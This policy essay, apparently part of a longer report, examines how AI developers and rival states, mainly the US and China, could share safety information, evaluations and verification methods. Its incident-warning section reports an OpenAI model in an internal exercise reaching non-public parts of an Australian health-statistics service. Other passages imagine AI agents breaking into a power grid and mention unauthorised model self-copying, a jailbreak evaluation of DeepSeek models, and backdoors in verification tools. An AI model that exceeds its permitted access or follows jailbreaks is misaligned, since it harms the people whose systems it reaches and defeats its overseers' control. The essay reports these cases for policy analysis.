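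*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and three other economists, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested a remedy for this kind of bias. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In the experiment, some factories instead got auditors assigned at random, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might recheck their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. A judgement about AI risk is harder to recheck than a pollution measurement, but random assignment and central funding would be easy to copy.

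Anthropic has accepted part of this argument. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that when the company announced it would pay Accenture, it also said pooled or government funding would be better. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, along with limits on the speed of AI progress. Under such laws, a company couldn't simply end an evaluator's access after a bad report. Amodei also wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas, and doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees on both points, despite calling Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

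Government involvement doesn't guarantee openness. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models with the leading AI companies and kept it private. If a public body saw everything but published nothing, outsiders would have to rely on its competence, as Silicon Valley Bank's depositors did.

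Full disclosure to a trusted body, with partial disclosure to the public, is still a workable compromise. Its main weakness in 2026 is that companies have too much control, since they can choose the evaluator, set the terms of access and decide what to redact. A government could assign evaluators, fund them through a levy on developers, and let a regulator review disputed redactions in private, without publishing any more trade secrets. Managed access under the chemical weapons treaty already works in a similar way, since the host can cover a sensitive item but still has to answer the inspectors' question.

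## What can rival states share, and what have they agreed so far?

No authority can order the United States and China to show each other their files, the way a government can order a company to show its files to a regulator. By early December 2026 the two countries had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. An American official said they had also agreed to keep humans in charge of major military operations. They had not agreed to any limit on building more capable AI. They could share much more without giving away important secrets, though some kinds of safety research are riskier to share than others.

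### Which research is safe to share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways a government could lose by working with a rival on technical safety. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, which would be a loss for a government that wanted those capabilities to itself. It might help the rival catch up. It might reveal other secrets, such as the weak points of a country's computer networks. It might give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides will use.

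They then consider how far each risk applies to four areas of research:

| Area of research | Makes AI more capable? | Helps the rival catch up? | Exposes other secrets? | Lets the rival do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods of verification | Rarely | Rarely, if the checks only confirm facts both sides know | Possibly, such as details of chips and data-centre security | Yes, through a backdoor that lets it fake compliance |
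| Shared protocols, such as safety procedures | Hardly | Hardly | Only if they go into detail on national security | Hardly, though states may push for standards that suit them |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computers and software | Possibly, because other researchers can use the same tools | Less likely, because each side can see what the other does with it | Possibly, details of existing national systems | Yes, through misuse or tampering |
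| Evaluations of models | Not directly | Yes, if testers share ways to get the best performance from a model | Yes, on subjects such as cyberattacks | Yes, if joint tests give it access to models |

Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols mostly consist of what everyone already knows. Verification can reveal less than an evaluation because it confirms a claim already made, whereas an evaluation can discover something new. For instance, confirming that a company trained its model on a particular dataset reveals less than finding out which data it used.

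Verification gets a good rating despite the two dangers listed in the table because Bucknall and colleagues think both are manageable. Engineers could develop the tools in public and pay people to find flaws, which would make a backdoor harder to hide. They could also build devices that work without detailed knowledge of the chips they monitor. But the rating applies mainly to research on verification. Two countries could develop a monitoring device together, using old chips and a public model, and still refuse to install it in their best data centres.

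These ratings are expert judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues don't try to measure the benefits of cooperation. The framework is still useful for sorting specific proposals. For example, governments could agree on a common definition of an AI incident and a standard form for reporting the date, the type of system and the harm. Filling in the form wouldn't make any model more capable, help a rival build one or give a rival access to a computer. There might still be a diplomatic problem, because each government could argue for a definition that covered the other's accidents better than its own.

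A joint test of whether a model could break into the controls of a power grid is much riskier. To make the test realistic, the testers would need to know how real grids are protected. A government that wanted such a weapon could also use the test scores as a target. And to find out how dangerous the model was, the testers would try to get its best performance, using techniques that the rival could then apply to its own models. Such techniques can be as simple as telling a model to "think step by step", which improved language models' performance on many tasks and which some developers later built into their models' standing instructions.

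The two governments could still cooperate on testing if they chose other subjects. They could compare methods for measuring how often a model gives false answers, or for checking whether its training data included the test questions. Each could then apply the better method to its own models.

Some safety methods are hard to share because they also make models more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This makes models more likely to do what people want, and it also made them much better products. In 2022 OpenAI researchers found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. If the method had been secret, a government that shared it for safety reasons would also have given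 its rival a large commercial advantage.

### Helping an enemy lock its weapons

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of its permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. President Kennedy had ordered such locks for American weapons in Europe in June 1962. Many of those weapons were on allied bases, and American officials worried that someone might use one without the president's permission. That December, John McNaughton, a senior lawyer at the Defense Department, described the locks in a public speech.

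The Soviet Union learned what the locks did and roughly how they worked, but not the codes or the design of the warheads. According to Bucknall and colleagues, who cite research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, the United States could share the idea because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons. Later locks would have been harder to share, because engineers built them deep inside the warhead and some could disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. Explaining them fully would have revealed more about the warhead.

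Sharing the lock's design served American interests even if the Soviet Union gave nothing back. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have killed millions of Americans and started a wider war. The lock reduced that danger without making Soviet weapons more powerful. But a government confident in its locks might have spread its weapons more widely or kept them closer to the front. Similarly, an AI safety method could encourage a rival to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

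The same reasoning can help a government decide whether to share an AI safety method. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an accident with a rival's model would do 100 units of damage to each country, and that a safety method would cut the chance of an accident from 5% to 3%. Sharing the method would spare the giver 2 units of damage on average. But if the method also improved the rival's models so much that the giver lost 3 units of advantage, sharing wouldn't be worthwhile. A method that only prevents accidents, as the lock did, is therefore the best candidate for sharing.

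Later cases were less encouraging. In the 1990s China asked for help with such locks, and the Clinton administration refused. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials considered offering the locks to Pakistan. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons but had not shared the locks. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a secret switch for turning off their weapons, which is the backdoor problem that Bucknall and colleagues describe.

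A safety method for AI may be easier to trust than a lock made abroad, because the recipient can study the published method and write its own software. McNaughton's speech also suggests that a government needn't wait for an agreement. If a laboratory found a reliable way to stop models from copying themselves without permission, and the method revealed nothing else of value, the laboratory could publish it for everyone, including Chinese developers.

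### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two sides had planned more meetings, but the Geneva channel did not continue under the next American president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

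Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At talks in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). On 25 September, at the end of the visit, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents.

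China confirmed both points. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round of the dialogue would be held in November. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the Chinese statement as one page long and "light on details".

Trump had already played down what the talks might achieve. According to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026), he wrote before meeting Xi on 24 September that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance".

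Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more practical agenda on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to remarks quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list these subjects.

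Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that they hadn't discussed how to define them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his position with Xi's call for cooperation on safety.

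The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent said that both leaders wanted a human involved before any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the Lima understanding beyond nuclear weapons. But nobody has said what counts as "major", and neither side could easily check the other's compliance, because that would require seeing how the other's military makes decisions. The promise may still be useful, since each government has its own reasons not to let a machine start a war.

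It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place as a separate meeting. The governments still hadn't announced a date on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The White House had promised only that the "next exchange" would occur by November. Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) treats this exchange as the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, where they discussed AI. If their officials also met, neither government seems to have publicised it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

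### A warning line without a threshold

The threshold for a warning is still unclear, and the two governments haven't said publicly who would answer one or what the recipient should do next. An accident from June 2026 shows why the threshold matters. During an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. A rule covering only accidents that harm China or the United States would exclude this one, but a Chinese developer running similar exercises could have used the warning.

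The United States and the Soviet Union made two agreements on sharing warnings of nuclear incidents, neither of which required them to reveal how their weapons worked. In 1971 each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. In 1987 they agreed to set up centres, staffed day and night, to handle such messages.

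A direct line between governments is of little use if one side won't answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart, who refused to speak to him. A technical channel between named officials might be less vulnerable to political anger, especially if they used it for routine messages. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy make a related point in the title of *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026).

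EconoTimes cites the writer Christopher LaRoche, who argues that without shared criteria one country could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack. A warning might not prevent that mistake. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese electricity network, and the US government told the Chinese government that nobody had ordered it. A government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. To be believed, the US government might have to share the agents' instructions and records of their reasoning, which could contain the developer's trade secrets.

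Secrecy would therefore limit how much a warning could prove, but it would matter less for stopping the damage. The Chinese operators would mainly need to know when the attack began, which computers it came from and how to block it. The two governments could share those facts immediately and argue about the cause later.

### Chips and copied answers

While the two governments were setting up these talks, they were also competing over hardware. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. It tightened the rules again on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The new measures also cover data centres in other countries where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, and that China had ordered few because it was trying to develop its own.

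The leaders met despite the dispute, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that they left it unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new restrictions could test the improvement in relations. Bessent saw no conflict between keeping humans involved in military decisions and competing over AI. He called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

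Export controls have little effect on warnings or common standards, because neither requires chips. They are a bigger problem for a verified limit on development. Such an agreement would start with each country declaring its chips, and an honest declaration by China would include hundreds of thousands of smuggled ones. Chinese companies would have to admit using banned hardware. The United States could promise not to punish anyone for declared chips, but that would partly reward the smuggling.

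The controls also encourage China to build its own chips. Monitoring devices designed for Nvidia's products might not work on those chips, and American inspectors would have less reason to trust any security features in them. But the controls also let the United States offer to sell China more chips if China places them in monitored data centres, much as the monitoring state in Coe and Vaynman's model rewards its rival for not arming.

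American companies also accuse Chinese competitors of copying their models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the evidence is in Anthropic's records. But the accusation makes joint testing harder, since a Chinese tester could save a model's answers for use in training.

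Limiting the number of questions would reduce this risk. A test with 10,000 questions would produce less than 0.1% of the number of exchanges that Anthropic says the three companies collected. The testers could also use a computer that reported scores and deleted the answers. Companies might still object that a few well-chosen questions could reveal something valuable, particularly about an unreleased model.

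### What other governments have done

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the document set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

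The Paris Call shows that companies and governments can make the same promises, even when the companies compete directly. It is weaker evidence about rival states, because the two most important ones did not sign. Even the signatories didn't have to reveal much, since the phrase "where appropriate" lets each of them decide when to admit a tester.

Government institutes have gone further with joint testing, but mostly among friendly countries, and China doesn't belong to their network. The American and British AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its full release in December 2024. That year, their counterparts in several other countries joined a pilot exercise that used testing software from Britain and Singapore to test a Meta model. Anyone could download the model's weights, so the exercise didn't put a developer's secrets at risk.

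Open weights also let a government test a rival's model without permission. In September 2025 the American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. With a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model tested answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. DeepSeek could have used the findings to improve its safeguards, but the American government presented them partly as a reason not to use Chinese models, which made the evaluation look more like competition than help.

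American and Chinese experts have cooperated on the science of AI risk. Bucknall and colleagues found that Chinese researchers had been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American papers on AI safety since 2017. The United States and China were also among the 30 countries that supported the 2024 interim International AI Safety Report. The report summarised mostly public research, so taking part exposed few secrets.

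### A rehearsal for verification

The new dialogue could also help the two countries prepare for verification before they decide whether they want a treaty. At a 2024 meeting in Venice, Chinese and Western scientists identified verification methods as a subject for cooperation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could slow them.

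The United States and the Soviet Union held a similar rehearsal in 1988. They had signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither had ratified it, and they disagreed about how to measure the size of an explosion. In the Joint Verification Experiment, American scientists measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. One method recorded how quickly the shock wave crushed a cable buried near the bomb. The instruments had to measure the explosion without picking up signals that would reveal the bomb's design. Two years later the governments agreed on detailed measurement rules, and the treaty took effect.

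An AI version could be much cheaper. Each country might run a declared training job on a small cluster of older chips, using a public model and public data. The other country's engineers would try to verify the declaration with power meters or by re-running samples of the job, while the hosts tried to hide a second job. Neither side would risk a valuable secret, and both would learn which methods fail. Bucknall and colleagues propose a similar project, a shared research cluster that would also test verifiable computing.

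Before the 1988 experiment, the two governments had already agreed what they wanted to limit, and Gorbachev was eager for arms control. This experiment would lack that advantage. A successful trial with a few old chips wouldn't persuade a government to limit its best ones, but it could remove the excuse that nobody knew how to check such a limit. It also wouldn't commit either country to the global governance that Kratsios opposes.

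### Where progress has stopped

The United States and China have made the most progress on incident warnings, which require little disclosure. They have done much less on the other four kinds of cooperation:

| Kind of cooperation | Position in early December 2026 | Main obstacle to going further |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety methods | Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices, but neither side has announced one | Some methods would also help the rival to compete |
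| Warning of incidents | A channel agreed, with no public threshold or staffing | Little effort so far, and perhaps fear of embarrassment |
| Common standards | Undefined "minimum guardrails" and a reported promise on military decisions | Trump's opposition to strong regulation |
| Outside evaluation | No known joint tests, though each country can test the other's public models | Distillation, trade secrets and military uses of the results |
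| Verified limits on development | No known negotiations | The American wish to stay ahead |

Secrecy is a poor explanation for most of these gaps. The two governments could name the officials who will answer the line, or define a reportable incident, without revealing anything about a model's weights or training. They have had only about ten weeks, so the delay may not mean much yet. The Soviet Union and the United States set up their first hotline in 1963 and took another eight years to reach the agreement on nuclear accidents. A government may also prefer a vague reporting threshold because a precise one would require it to report its own embarrassing accidents.

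Rivalry explains more, especially the lack of any talks on limiting development. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, so his lack of will is largely a result of the rivalry. Xi has called for cooperation on safety, but he has less to lose, because a slowdown would hurt the leading country more than the one behind. Nobody has tested whether he would accept limits on Chinese developers or let foreigners check them.

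Secrecy might be part of the reason for this lack of will. A president who thinks that China could hide a large project has less reason to consider a limit, even if he never mentions verification. But Trump has objected to strong regulation of AI in general, including domestic rules that the American government could enforce with its own inspectors. Better verification wouldn't answer that objection. It would matter more to a president who wanted a limit but doubted that China would keep to it.
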